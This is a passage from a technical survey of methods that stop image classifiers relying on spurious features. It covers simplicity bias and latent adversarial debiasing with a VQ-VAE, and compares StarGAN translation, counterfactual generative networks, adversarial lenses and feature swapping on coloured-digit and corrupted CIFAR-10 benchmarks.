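where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the bias ratio. At a bias ratio of 75%, the spurious feature must be more than twice as strong as the core feature. At 100%, it only has to be stronger.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* tied the label to several features of simple drawings at once, and also measured how complex each feature is. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on one feature at a time and recorded how many parameters they needed to get fewer than 1% of training labels wrong. They needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order closely matched the networks' preferences when all the features were available. Without colour, they relied mostly on scale.

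The same kind of test gave a less clear result on photographs of faces. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no feature dominated. The three together did not account for the networks' accuracy on images like the training ones, so the networks probably also used a feature that nobody had labelled. Unlabelled features make claims about ordinary photographs harder to check. For example, Hermann and colleagues repeat the common view that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classify mainly by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this view.

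More training data can overcome simplicity bias, but only if the easy feature sometimes fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule has a fixed cost $C$, the bits needed to describe it, and an extra cost $D$ for each label that it predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples the total is $C + ND$. If colour is the simpler rule and shape the more accurate one, shape becomes cheaper once

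$$N > \frac{C_{\text{shape}} - C_{\text{colour}}}{D_{\text{colour}} - D_{\text{shape}}}$$

Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of the coloured digits with partial correlations. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. When the spurious correlation is complete, predicting the label from colour produces no errors, so $D_{\text{colour}}$ is zero and shape never gains an advantage over colour, however many images researchers collect.

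### When the spurious feature is not the easier one

LfF and latent adversarial debiasing both assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. This holds on the usual benchmarks partly because researchers chose the features that way. When Nam and colleagues made colour the intended label and the digit the spurious feature, the correlation no longer lowered the accuracy of standard training. They call a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy and "benign" if it does not. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), LfF fails on the swapped task.

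*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports the same pattern in medical and other images, where a spurious feature did harm only if it was easier to learn than the core feature, though the amount of harm varied. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes an exception in those results, a set of Japanese characters with an added patch. Removing the patch at test time lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed well above chance and varied more between training runs. An easy spurious feature also has to be correlated strongly enough with the label to do harm. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), networks still learned the digits when the correlation with colour was weaker.

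A scanner might leave a faint noise pattern on every image of a diseased patient, while the disease causes an obvious lesion. If the lesion and the noise both predict the label perfectly, simplicity bias favours the lesion, and standard training is likely to find the intended rule. A method that removes whatever the network learns first would remove the lesion. Standard training is less reliable if some lesions are ambiguous, because the noise is then the better predictor. Marty and colleagues created a similar case by adding small watermarks to their digit images. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and on the watermarks when trained on more.

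A harder spurious feature can therefore still do harm and may be difficult to notice. *Beyond Distribution Shift* recommends looking for spurious features early in training, when networks learn the easy ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes two shortcuts in Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a bird's background partly predicts its type. Networks learned one shortcut faster than the bird type and the other more slowly, so a check early in training could miss the slower one.

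If the two features are equally easy to learn, the starting weights can determine how much the network relies on each, as they do in logistic regression with two equal inputs. A method that separates features by how easy they are to learn could not separate these two.

### How much information each feature carries

Darlow and colleagues argue that the core signal must carry more information about the label than the spurious signal, even though the spurious signal is easier to find. They base this on the data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In their causal diagram, the label $y$ depends only on the core cause $z_1$. Once $z_1$ is known, the spurious cause $z_2$ says nothing more about the label, even in the selected data. It follows that

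$$I(y; z_2) \le I(y; z_1)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The theorem allows the two sides to be equal, and under complete correlation they are. With ten equally common digits, the label contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and the digit and the colour each reveal all of them. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, colour still reveals about 3.26 bits.

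The inequality also applies to the hidden cause, not to what is visible in the image. Some handwritten digits are hard to read, so the visible shape can provide slightly less than 3.32 bits while the colour provides all of them. The spurious feature, colour, is then more informative than shape in the training images, so a method that searched for the most informative feature would choose it.

This does not undermine latent adversarial debiasing, which depends on colour being easier to learn, not on its carrying less information. *Beyond Distribution Shift* uses a measure better suited to differences in ease, $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only the information that a given family of models can extract. Colour and shape can carry the same number of bits even when a simple classifier can extract far more of them from colour.

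## Latent adversarial debiasing, premise by premise

Simplicity bias makes standard training fail on the coloured digits, but it can also help find the feature responsible. If a small network trained on these images learns only colour, then an edit that makes its predictions less confident should change the colour. Darlow and colleagues use this idea in latent adversarial debiasing (LAD). They edit each training image until a small classifier can no longer predict its label confidently, keep the original label, and train a new classifier on the edited images. LAD needs no images whose colour conflicts with their label, and nobody has to identify colour as the spurious feature.

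Editing the pixels directly would not work well, because the edit could be an adversarial perturbation that confuses the classifier while the background still looks red. Darlow and colleagues therefore edit a compressed code of the image and rebuild the image from the edited code.

### The autoencoder and its codebook

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. LAD uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), whose codes are made up of entries from a fixed list called the codebook. The encoder shrinks the image in several stages to a spatial grid of vectors, as *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains, so each vector describes roughly one region of the image. Quantisation then replaces each vector $v$ with the nearest codebook entry:

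$$\text{quantise}(v) = c_k, \quad k = \arg\min_j \|v - c_j\|_2$$

Training uses no labels and adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codebook entries together so that the rebuilt image resembles the original. In LAD each entry is a list of 64 numbers, and the codebook has 20 entries for the digits and 2056 for corrupted CIFAR-10. One grid position can therefore hold about 4.3 bits for the digits ($\log_2 20$) and about 11 bits for corrupted CIFAR-10.

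### The small classifier and the walk

The small classifier, $f$, takes the latent code $h$ and returns a probability for each label. It has one hidden layer of 100 units. Darlow and colleagues train it in the standard way on the original labels and keep it small so that it will rely on the easier feature.

They then change each image's code in a series of small steps, which they call an adversarial walk. The steps raise the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities $p_k$ over the labels:

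$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With ten labels, the entropy is 0 bits if $f$ gives one label all the probability, and about 3.32 bits if it gives every label 10%.

Most adversarial attacks instead raise the loss on the correct label, which often makes the classifier confidently wrong. For a 0 on a red background, that could mean turning the background green, because $f$ associates green with the digit 1. If the attack turned most 0s green and most 1s blue, colour would again predict the label, and the new classifier could learn the new colours. Raising entropy should lead to a colour that $f$ associates with no particular digit. This reasoning favours entropy, but Darlow and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two targets. They name as related an earlier method from *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020), which trains a network to make image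 edits that either raise the loss or push the prediction towards the least likely answer, with a penalty on large pixel changes.

Each step of the walk uses the gradient $g = \partial H / \partial h$, which gives the direction in which small changes to the code raise the entropy fastest. Darlow and colleagues standardise it by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken over all the numbers in that image's gradient:

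$$\delta = \alpha \cdot \frac{g - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the step size. If the code contains $n$ numbers, every step has length $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ before quantisation, whatever the size of the raw gradient.

Rescaling matters because the raw gradient almost vanishes when $f$ is very confident. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a score $s$, where a larger $s$ means more confidence in the first label. The gradient of the entropy (in natural logarithms) with respect to $s$ has size $|s|\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first label. This is about 0.2 at $s = 1$ and about 430 times smaller at $s = 10$, where $p$ is 99.995%. Without rescaling, the images with the strongest spurious signal would hardly change. But rescaling also keeps the steps at full length near the maximum entropy, where the raw gradient shrinks, so the walk does not slow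 down by itself and someone has to choose the number of steps.

After each step, the program quantises the code again. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a typical 64-number vector moves a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.8$. If it is now closest to a different codebook entry, it becomes that entry, and otherwise it returns to where it was. The decoder has learned to decode only codebook entries, so a vector between them might confuse $f$ but decode to something unlike any real image. Darlow and colleagues tried ordinary autoencoders first and concluded that the walk needs a strong constraint of this kind.

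Earlier work kept adversarial images plausible by training a separate generative model for each class. That would not help here, because a model trained only on red 0s cannot produce them in another colour. LAD instead uses one codebook for all classes, but this does not guarantee a plausible picture. The codebook restricts each grid position separately, so the walk can still put entries side by side that never occur together in real images.

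### One red 0 from start to finish

Suppose a training image shows a white 0 on a red background. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the codebook size, the number of steps and the maximum entropy.

1. The encoder turns the image into a grid of 7 × 7 vectors, and quantisation replaces each with one of the 20 codebook entries. Thirty positions get an entry that stands for a plain red patch. Most of the others get entries for pieces of a curved white stroke on red.
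2. The small classifier gives the label 0 a probability of 97% and splits the rest equally among the other nine labels. The entropy is 0.29 bits.
3. The gradient is largest at the plain patches because $f$ relies on colour. The first step moves some of them close enough to the entry for a plain green patch to become green.
4. After five steps, $f$ gives the label 0 a probability of 55%, and the entropy is 2.42 bits. After 20 steps the probability is 12% and the entropy is almost at its maximum of 3.32 bits. The background now mixes several colours, but the stroke follows the same path.
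5. The decoder rebuilds the image, which still shows a 0 and keeps the label 0.

The program does this for every training image. The final classifier, a 20-layer image network called ResNet-20, learns from the rebuilt images in the standard way. Darlow and colleagues also vary these images at random during training, with shifted crops for all datasets, small rotations and changes of scale for the digits, and mirror flips for the photographs.

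### Settings and accuracies

Darlow and colleagues tested LAD at a bias ratio of 100% on three datasets: digits on coloured backgrounds, digits that are themselves coloured (the foreground), and corrupted CIFAR-10. A brief search led them to these settings:

| Dataset | Codebook entries | Steps | Step size $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-coloured digits | 20 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Foreground-coloured digits | 20 | 7 | 0.1 |
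| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2056 | 4 | 0.07 |

The paper reports accuracy with the spurious feature independent of the label and with it held constant, for example with every digit white on black. Standard training used the same ResNet-20 on the original images.

| Dataset | Training | Spurious feature independent | Spurious feature constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-coloured digits | LAD | 98.82% | 95.35% |
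| | Standard | 0.00% | 10.64% |
| Foreground-coloured digits | LAD | 98.86% | 98.34% |
| | Standard | 0.01% | 9.90% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | LAD | 39.93% | 51.89% |
| | Standard | 12.16% | 21.49% |

On both sets of digits, LAD came close to the accuracy that networks reach on ordinary MNIST. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it roughly tripled the accuracy of standard training in the independent test, but still got most images wrong. LfF scored 31.66% on that dataset when 0.5% of the training images were conflicting and 41.37% when 1% were, so LAD did about as well with no conflicting images as LfF did with 1%. The gains in the paper's abstract, such as 76.12 points on background-coloured digits, compare LAD with other methods at lower bias ratios.

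All these accuracies come from the inventors' own experiments, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Darlow and colleagues posted the paper in November 2020, when it was under review for a conference. They link to the ReBias code they used to make one of the datasets, but not to any code for LAD. Darlow's doctoral thesis, *Learning reliable representations when proxy objectives fail* (2022), presents the method again.

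Later papers have developed similar ideas without testing LAD. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) also trains an autoencoder to mislead a classifier and uses the resulting images to make the classifier more robust. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), by Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, presents the method most similar to LAD, which also edits images to raise a classifier's entropy and needs no conflicting images. It does not cite LAD or compare results with it.

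### What has to be true for LAD to work

LAD's argument has four premises:

1. The latent code separates the core and spurious features well enough for the walk to change one without the other.
2. The small classifier uses only the spurious feature.
3. Raising the small classifier's entropy removes the spurious feature from the image and leaves the core feature.
4. The final classifier then learns the core feature.

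The final accuracies test all four premises together. High accuracy on the digits is good evidence that all four hold there, but low accuracy does not show which one failed.

#### Whether the code separates the two features

The training set contains no green 0, so shape and colour never vary separately in the images used to train the autoencoder. Any separation between them has to come from how the autoencoder represents images. Separating them is fairly easy when the background is coloured, because many regions contain colour but no part of the digit, and the walk can recolour those regions without changing the digit's strokes. In the edited images that Darlow and colleagues show, the digit shapes are almost unchanged.

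When the foreground is coloured, every coloured region contains part of the digit. To turn a red curve green, the walk needs a codebook entry for a green curve of the same shape. If all the green training digits are 1s, the codebook may contain only straight green strokes, and choosing one would change the shape as well as the colour. This may explain why some of the nines visibly changed shape. The damage did not lower accuracy in the independent test, where LAD scored 98.86%, so most of the edited digits probably kept enough of their shape.

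Corrupted CIFAR-10 is much harder. Its ten corruptions are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. An encoder could represent a change in brightness separately from the object, but pixelation destroys detail. If every photograph of one class is pixelated, the training set no longer contains the fine features of that class, and no edit to the latent code can recover them. Darlow and colleagues also note that their autoencoder produces blurry reconstructions, and they call for a better autoencoder.

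Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) doubted this premise. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, they argued that a strong correlation between the spurious feature and the label keeps methods like LAD from obtaining the core features. They did not test LAD, and the results on digits count against the objection as a general claim. Their method, DisEnt, uses conflicting images to separate the features and fails on coloured digits without them. The objection is more plausible on corrupted CIFAR-10.

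Duboudin and colleagues tested how much separating features matters in their own system. Its encoder learns to leave out whatever a first classifier uses, and its decoder combines this reduced code with that classifier's features. On coloured digits, a small version of the full system reached 98.4% accuracy. When they removed the training objectives that separate the features, keeping only the objective of raising entropy and a penalty for changing the image, accuracy fell to between 25.6% and 67.1%, depending on the weight given to entropy. The edits removed too little information at the lowest weight and destroyed too much at high weights.

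Unlike LAD, this stripped-down version has no codebook and trains the encoder and decoder to produce the edits, but the number of steps in LAD plausibly involves the same trade-off. Multiplying the number of steps by the step size gives a rough limit on how far a typical number in the code can move, which is 2.0 for coloured backgrounds, 0.7 for coloured foregrounds and 0.28 for corrupted photographs. Darlow and colleagues chose a shorter walk where the features were harder to separate.

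#### Whether the small classifier ignores the core feature

Experiments on other images support this premise when the correlation is complete. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used images with a simple spurious feature in the top half and a more complex core feature in the bottom half. At a bias ratio of 100%, networks relied only on the simple feature and misclassified every example in at least one combination of label and spurious feature (a worst-group accuracy of 0%). At 99% and 95%, they also learned the core feature well.

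LAD may therefore be less suited to a partial correlation than to a complete one. If $f$ learns some of the digit's shape from conflicting images, the walk will edit the shape too. Darlow and colleagues tested LAD only at 100% correlation, so their results do not show whether this happens. Training $f$ only briefly might help, since Fazla and Hashemi found that the spurious feature's contribution to a network's scores settles much sooner than the core feature's.

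A small example shows why it is not enough for $f$ to rely *mostly* on the spurious feature. Suppose each code has a spurious number of size 2 and a core number of size 1, so that one class has the code $(2, 1)$ and the other $(-2, -1)$. A linear classifier whose weights start at zero learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Its entropy is highest where its score is zero, and the fastest way there from $(2, 1)$ is to reduce both numbers in the same ratio until the edited code is $(0, 0)$. The other class ends at the same point, so the final classifier has nothing left to learn.

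Quantisation can prevent this. Suppose the codebook allows the values $-2$, $0$ and $2$ for the spurious number but only $-1$ and $1$ for the core number. A step that covers 60% of the distance to zero gives $(0.8, 0.4)$, and the nearest allowed code is $(0, 1)$, which removes the spurious feature and leaves the core feature intact. In this example quantisation undoes small changes to the core feature as well as keeping the image plausible. This works only if the codebook has a neutral value for the spurious feature and none for the core feature, which nobody has checked for LAD's codebooks.

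Digits suit LAD better than this example does, because all the 0s have nearly the same colour but different shapes, so a network with 100 hidden units can learn the colour much more easily than the shape. A digit's shape is also spread over many grid positions and can survive changes to a few of them. The premise would still be easy to test by giving $f$ the codes of green 0s and counting how often it predicts 0 and how often 1. Darlow and colleagues do not report such a test.

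#### Whether high entropy means the spurious feature has gone

An image can confuse the small classifier and still contain the spurious feature. Duboudin and colleagues argue that raising the entropy of the first classifier changes the bias without removing it. For example, suppose a code contains two numbers that both describe colour, equal to $(1, 1)$ for every 0 and $(-1, -1)$ for every 1, and $f$ gives them weights of 2 and 1. Moving along the gradient until the score is zero takes the 0s to $(-0.2, 0.4)$ and the 1s to $(0.2, -0.4)$. The small classifier can no longer tell them apart, but a new classifier still can from either number alone. In an image, this would correspond to turning red into one muddy colour and green into another.

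Their solution is to raise the entropy of the final classifier, which keeps learning while the decoder produces new edits. If the edited images still contain a usable trace of colour, the final classifier learns it and becomes more confident, and the decoder then has to remove it too. In LAD, $f$ stays fixed during the walk, so nothing corrects for a trace that $f$ does not use.

The objection is sound in principle, but the leftover colour cannot have mattered much on LAD's coloured digits. A final classifier that relied on it would have made many mistakes on digits whose colour was independent of their class, and LAD's classifier misclassified fewer than 2% of them. Its accuracy on background-coloured digits dropped from 98.82% to 95.35% when the colours were constant, which suggests some remaining sensitivity to colour. However, the black backgrounds may have been unfamiliar, because possibly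 none of the ten training classes had one.

Coloured digits are also a weak test of whether raising entropy is useful. Duboudin and colleagues removed the entropy objective from their small system and kept the parts that separate features, and it still scored 97.7% on coloured digits. But it failed on two sets of CIFAR-10 photographs with a small added square. Removing the objective cut accuracy from 69.2% to 16.0% when the square's colour predicted the class, and from 67.3% to 17.3% when the square was always red and its position predicted the class. In the second set, the system without the objective replaced the red square with a brown one in the same place, so its position still predicted the label. Running LAD on these photographs would be useful, because a local mark tests the entropy walk more severely than a colour does.

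#### Whether the final classifier learns what remains

If the core feature is the only useful feature in the edited images, standard training should learn it, and on the digits it evidently did. The results on corrupted CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret, because remaining traces of the corruption, harm done by the walk and blur from the autoencoder could each have lowered accuracy.

Holding the damage constant at test time raised accuracy from 39.93% to 51.89%, probably because some of the damaged test images are hard to recognise no matter what a classifier has learned. That is far below the 77.4% that Duboudin and colleagues obtained by standard training on ordinary CIFAR-10, although they used a larger network and did not randomly vary the images.

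Two further experiments, which Darlow and colleagues do not report, could narrow down the cause. Researchers could pass undamaged photographs through the autoencoder without the walk and train a classifier on the results, to measure how much the blur harms classification. They could also train a new classifier to recognise the original type of damage from the edited images, with the object's class held fixed, to see how much of the spurious feature remains. Holding the class fixed requires photographs of each class with several kinds of damage, which the training set lacks but researchers can make.

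### When the intended feature is the easier one

Suppose instead that the people who labelled the coloured digits meant the labels to refer to colour, which makes colour the core feature. The training set is the same as before, so every step of LAD gives the same result. The small classifier learns colour, the walk removes this core feature, and the final classifier learns shape.

LAD's measured accuracy limits how well it could score if the label meant the colour. When test colours are independent of the digit, the accuracies under the two meanings add up to at most 110%, so a classifier that scores 98.82% on shape can score at most 11.18% on colour. If the test contains no images whose colour matches the digit, as standard training's score of 0.00% suggests, the limit is only 1.18%. Standard training would have scored close to 100% on colour, so applying LAD would remove nearly all of the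 classifier's accuracy.

Darlow acknowledges in the thesis that "easy" and "complex" are purely relative in this method, so the user has to know that the easier feature is the spurious one. That is a safe assumption on the usual benchmarks, but *Complexity Matters* finds that several popular debiasing methods fail when the spurious and core features are similarly complex. It tests methods that look for conflicting examples, but LAD has the same weakness. If both features are equally easy to learn, the small classifier may use both, and the walk would then edit both.

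The autoencoder can also change which feature is easier to learn. *Generative modelling in latent space* points out that most of the information in an image doesn't affect how people perceive it, and that a good latent code leaves that information out. In the earlier example, an obvious lesion and faint scanner noise both predict a disease. If the codebook is too small to represent the noise, the small classifier can learn only from the lesion, and the walk will remove the lesion. The rebuilt images would then contain neither feature, whereas compression alone would have solved the problem by removing only the noise.

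To guard against removing a useful feature, Duboudin and colleagues train their final classifier on both the original and the edited images. Their larger network scored 99.8% on digits in the training colours and 97.3% on digits that all had the same average colour, so it classified well with or without the help of colour. But neither test includes digits whose colour and shape point to different labels, such as a green 0. On those digits, a classifier that has learned both features still has to favour one, and training on both sets of images does not determine which.

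## Other ways to generate images that break the correlation

LAD edits a latent code until a small classifier's prediction is uncertain. Other methods try to generate the missing images more directly, such as a green 0, and train a classifier on them. An ordinary generative model trained on the same data is little help because it copies the correlation. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on digits with one colour per class and found that moving along a single latent dimension changed colour and shape together. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also inherit spurious correlations from their training data, according to *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026).

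A generator therefore needs an assumption that the training images do not supply and a rule for labelling its output. For example, a green 0 made from a red 0 is useful if it is labelled 0. But if the edit also changes the 0 into a 1 and the label stays 0, the classifier learns to label a 1 as a 0.

### Translating the colour and keeping the digit

An image translation network redraws a picture from one category so that it looks like a picture from another. A well-known failure of these networks is that, when turning an apple into an orange, they may keep the apple's shape and change only its colour and texture. Jung and colleagues use this failure to remove spurious correlations. Their translation network is StarGAN, whose generator $G(x, y')$ redraws an image $x$ for a target label $y'$. During training, a second network scores how real the result looks, and a part of it called the domain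 classifier predicts the label.

1. StarGAN trains on the original images and labels. Its domain classifier learns to recognise a 1 by its green colour, just as an ordinary classifier would.
2. The generator is rewarded when the domain classifier gives its picture the target label. To turn a red 0 into a "1", it only has to make the 0 green. It must also be able to translate the picture back, which encourages it to leave everything else alone.
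3. For each training image, the program picks a target label at random and translates the image. Both versions keep the original label.
4. A new classifier learns from both versions. An added contrastive loss rewards it for giving the two versions similar internal codes.

A randomly chosen target is the image's own label one time in ten. If every translation worked perfectly, colour would match the label in all of the originals and a tenth of the translations, which is 55% of the new classifier's training images. Colour would still help predict the label, but it would no longer do so correctly for every image.

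Jung and colleagues checked that StarGAN picks up the spurious feature. On biased data, its domain classifier became almost perfect on aligned images but stayed much less accurate on conflicting ones. They also trained two classifiers on unbiased digits, one for colour and one for shape, to evaluate StarGAN's images. As StarGAN trained, its images quickly came to match the target label's colour, while their shapes matched the target digit less and less.

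The contrastive loss works on batches. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ versions, and $\text{sim}_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity between the codes of versions $i$ and $j$. If $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, their loss is

$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\text{sim}_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.01. The loss is small when a version's code is much closer to its partner's than to any other code in the batch. Partners usually differ in colour, so a code based on colour does badly and a code based on shape does better. The program also crops the images at random. It does not distort their colours at random, a common step in contrastive learning that would have attacked the digits' spurious feature directly.

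With no conflicting images in training, the accuracies were these:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Standard training | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | digit | colour | 12.53% | 96.16% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of damage | 16.05% | 28.44% |
| BFFHQ | young or old | gender | 37.93% | 48.80% |

BFFHQ is a set of face photographs. The training set contains young women and old men, and the test set contains only young men and old women. A classifier that used only gender would therefore score 0% on the test, while random guessing would score 50%. The 48.80% accuracy shows that the classifier relies less on gender than one trained the standard way, but it still gets slightly more than half of the test faces wrong. An appendix reports accuracies at the end of training of 42.80% on BFFHQ and 31.24% on corrupted CIFAR-10. The paper does not explain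 why these differ from the main results.

An ablation on corrupted CIFAR-10 tested the method with one component removed at a time. Standard training scored 16.04%. Adding the contrastive loss and random crops without translation gave 18.29%, and adding translation without the contrastive loss gave 24.25%. The full method reached 28.44%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from translation, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss helps because the translations are incomplete. LAD scored 39.93% on a dataset of the same name, though with a different network and possibly different images.

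A better translator might help. Switching to StarGAN v2, a network about six times as large, raised accuracy from 42.75% to 47.80% when 5% of the training images were conflicting. The paper also lists a rise from 31.50% to 32.30% with no conflicting images, but that row is probably mislabelled, because the 31.50% and the standard-training figure beside it match the main results for 0.5% conflicting images.

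The method is prone to errors when the domain classifier uses both features. The gap between the two referees was much smaller with faces than with digits, so the translations were changing some signs of age along with gender. If the translated image of a young woman looks like an old man, it still has the label "young". The ordinary loss then trains on a wrong label, and the contrastive loss adds to the error by rewarding the classifier for giving a young face and an old face the same code.

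### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger avoid relying on which feature is easier. They assume instead that an image consists of an object's shape, its texture and a background, and they build a generator with one network for each. Their counterfactual generative network (CGN) combines the three outputs by a fixed formula:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

Here $m$ is a mask that is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere, $f$ is a picture filled with the object's texture, $b$ is the background, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. During training, all three networks receive the same label, so the generator learns to imitate the real images. Afterwards, the program draws the three labels independently, so an image can combine the mask of a 0 with the colour of a 1.

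This works only if each network generates only what it is meant to. For the digits, the texture network has a layer that cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, so the network can't easily produce a recognisable digit. Another loss term pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1 and keeps the mask from covering nearly all or nearly none of the image.

Sauer and Geiger tested CGN on three sets of digits. In the first, the digit's colour matched the label, and in the second, the background colour did too. The third, Wildlife MNIST, replaced the colours with striped and veined textures. CGN produced combinations that had not appeared in training.

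| Training images | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The middle row is a control, with extra pictures from a generator that keeps the correlation. These pictures barely help, so the improvement comes from the new combinations rather than from having more pictures.

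The labels become wrong if the networks don't each generate their own part of the image. Sauer and Geiger saw this on ImageNet when they removed the loss that trains either the texture or the background network. The mask collapsed to cover everything or nothing, so one network generated the whole image. That network's label then determined the object, but the classifier was still trained to predict the shape network's label, which was now unrelated to the image. Even the complete system had smaller faults on ImageNet, such as patches of sky in the texture of a distant bird.

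The user of CGN decides which feature is intended by choosing which network's label the classifier should predict. Choosing the texture network's label would produce a colour classifier. Sauer and Geiger also tried to identify the intended feature from the data. They trained one classifier for each feature on CGN's double-coloured digits and tested all three on data where the colours matched the label 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. The shape classifier scored about 85% each time, while the background-colour classifier rose from 82.5% to 90.2%. The stable score identifies shape as the intended feature, but someone with only the 100% data would have seen the background-colour classifier score highest.

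The fixed formula also limits where CGN applies. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) argues that the formula does not extend to images whose underlying factors are unknown, and Sauer and Geiger themselves note that medical images often have no clear foreground. Corrupted CIFAR-10 would also fit the formula poorly, because pixelation affects both the object and the background and belongs to none of the three parts.

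### An adversarial lens for self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from labels that a program produces without human help. For example, the program rotates each photograph by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network has to predict the angle. The aim is for the network to learn features of objects that a simple classifier can later use for other tasks. But a watermark reveals the rotation just as well as the position of a dog's head does.

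*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, by Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, puts a small image-editing network, the lens, in front of the main one. The lens trains to make the rotation task harder, and the main network trains to solve it anyway. The lens minimises

$$A + \lambda R$$

where $A$ is low when the main network does badly, $R$ is the squared change to the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much change costs. The assumption is close to LAD's: features that a network finds first are also the ones an adversary can most easily remove.

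The researchers tested this by adding a small arrow to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose direction revealed the rotation. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features to name the object. Accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% on photographs that never had arrows. When a slight shift between the colour channels revealed the rotation instead, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with no added shortcut, the lens raised accuracy by about two to four percentage points across four such tasks.

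The lens also removes useful features. In the rotation task it altered dogs' eyes and noses even when changes were heavily penalised, and their legs when the penalty was lower. To keep such features available, Minderer and colleagues compute each image's features twice, with and without the lens, and give both sets to the final classifier.

That safeguard relies on the final classifier learning from new labels that do not follow the shortcut. On the coloured digits, all the labels follow colour perfectly, so a classifier given both sets of features could go back to using colour. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ by comparing accuracy on the final task, which someone with only fully correlated data cannot measure. *Localized Shortcut Removal* describes the lens as restricted to self-supervised learning. The researchers saw supervised learning as a next step, but that move would take away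 the labels that both the safeguard and the choice of $\lambda$ depend on.

### Swapping features between images

DisEnt, the method of Lee and colleagues that needs conflicting images, mixes features instead of generating images. One encoder produces an intrinsic code $z_i$, meant to hold the shape, and another produces a bias code $z_b$, meant to hold the colour. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the bias codes within each batch. The shape code of a red 0 may then be paired with the colour code of a green 1, and the main classifier is trained to predict 0.

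An experiment on coloured digits explains why Lee and colleagues wanted more conflicting examples. They compared two ways of training:

- In one, conflicting images filled half of every batch but came from a small pool, 1% of the dataset. Accuracy was 67.19%.
- In the other, they filled only 1% of every batch but came from a pool five times as large. Accuracy was 77.97%.

Variety mattered more than repetition. Showing a few green 0s many times does not cover all the ways people write a 0. Swapping trains the classifier on the full range of shapes found in the plentiful red 0s, but in other colours.

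Getting shape and colour into different codes is difficult. DisEnt separates them with the same weights as LfF, which emphasise images that a biased network gets wrong. Without conflicting images there are none to emphasise, and both encoders can learn colour. The first code of a red 0 then still contains "red" after the program swaps the second code. The main classifier can answer 0 from "red" alone, so swapping doesn't force it to use shape. This fits DisEnt's near-chance accuracy in Jung and colleagues' test without conflicting images.

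Swapping too early causes the opposite error, because the bias code may still contain part of the digit's shape. The combined code then describes two digits but has the label of only one. With 1% conflicting images, accuracy was 74.03% without swapping, 72.29% with swapping from the start and 81.73% with delayed swapping. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, partly because conflicting examples are scarce.

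### Which label an edited image should have

A counterfactual edit is a small, realistic change that makes a classifier switch to a chosen target label. The methods so far aim to keep the original label after such a change. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, do the reverse and give the edited image the target label, even though to a person it usually still looks like the original class. For an image $x$ and target $\tilde{y}$, they look for the picture $x'$ that minimises

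$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \gamma \mathcal{L}(x', \tilde{y}) - \tau \hat{q}(x', \tilde{y}) + \beta \|x' - x\|_0$$

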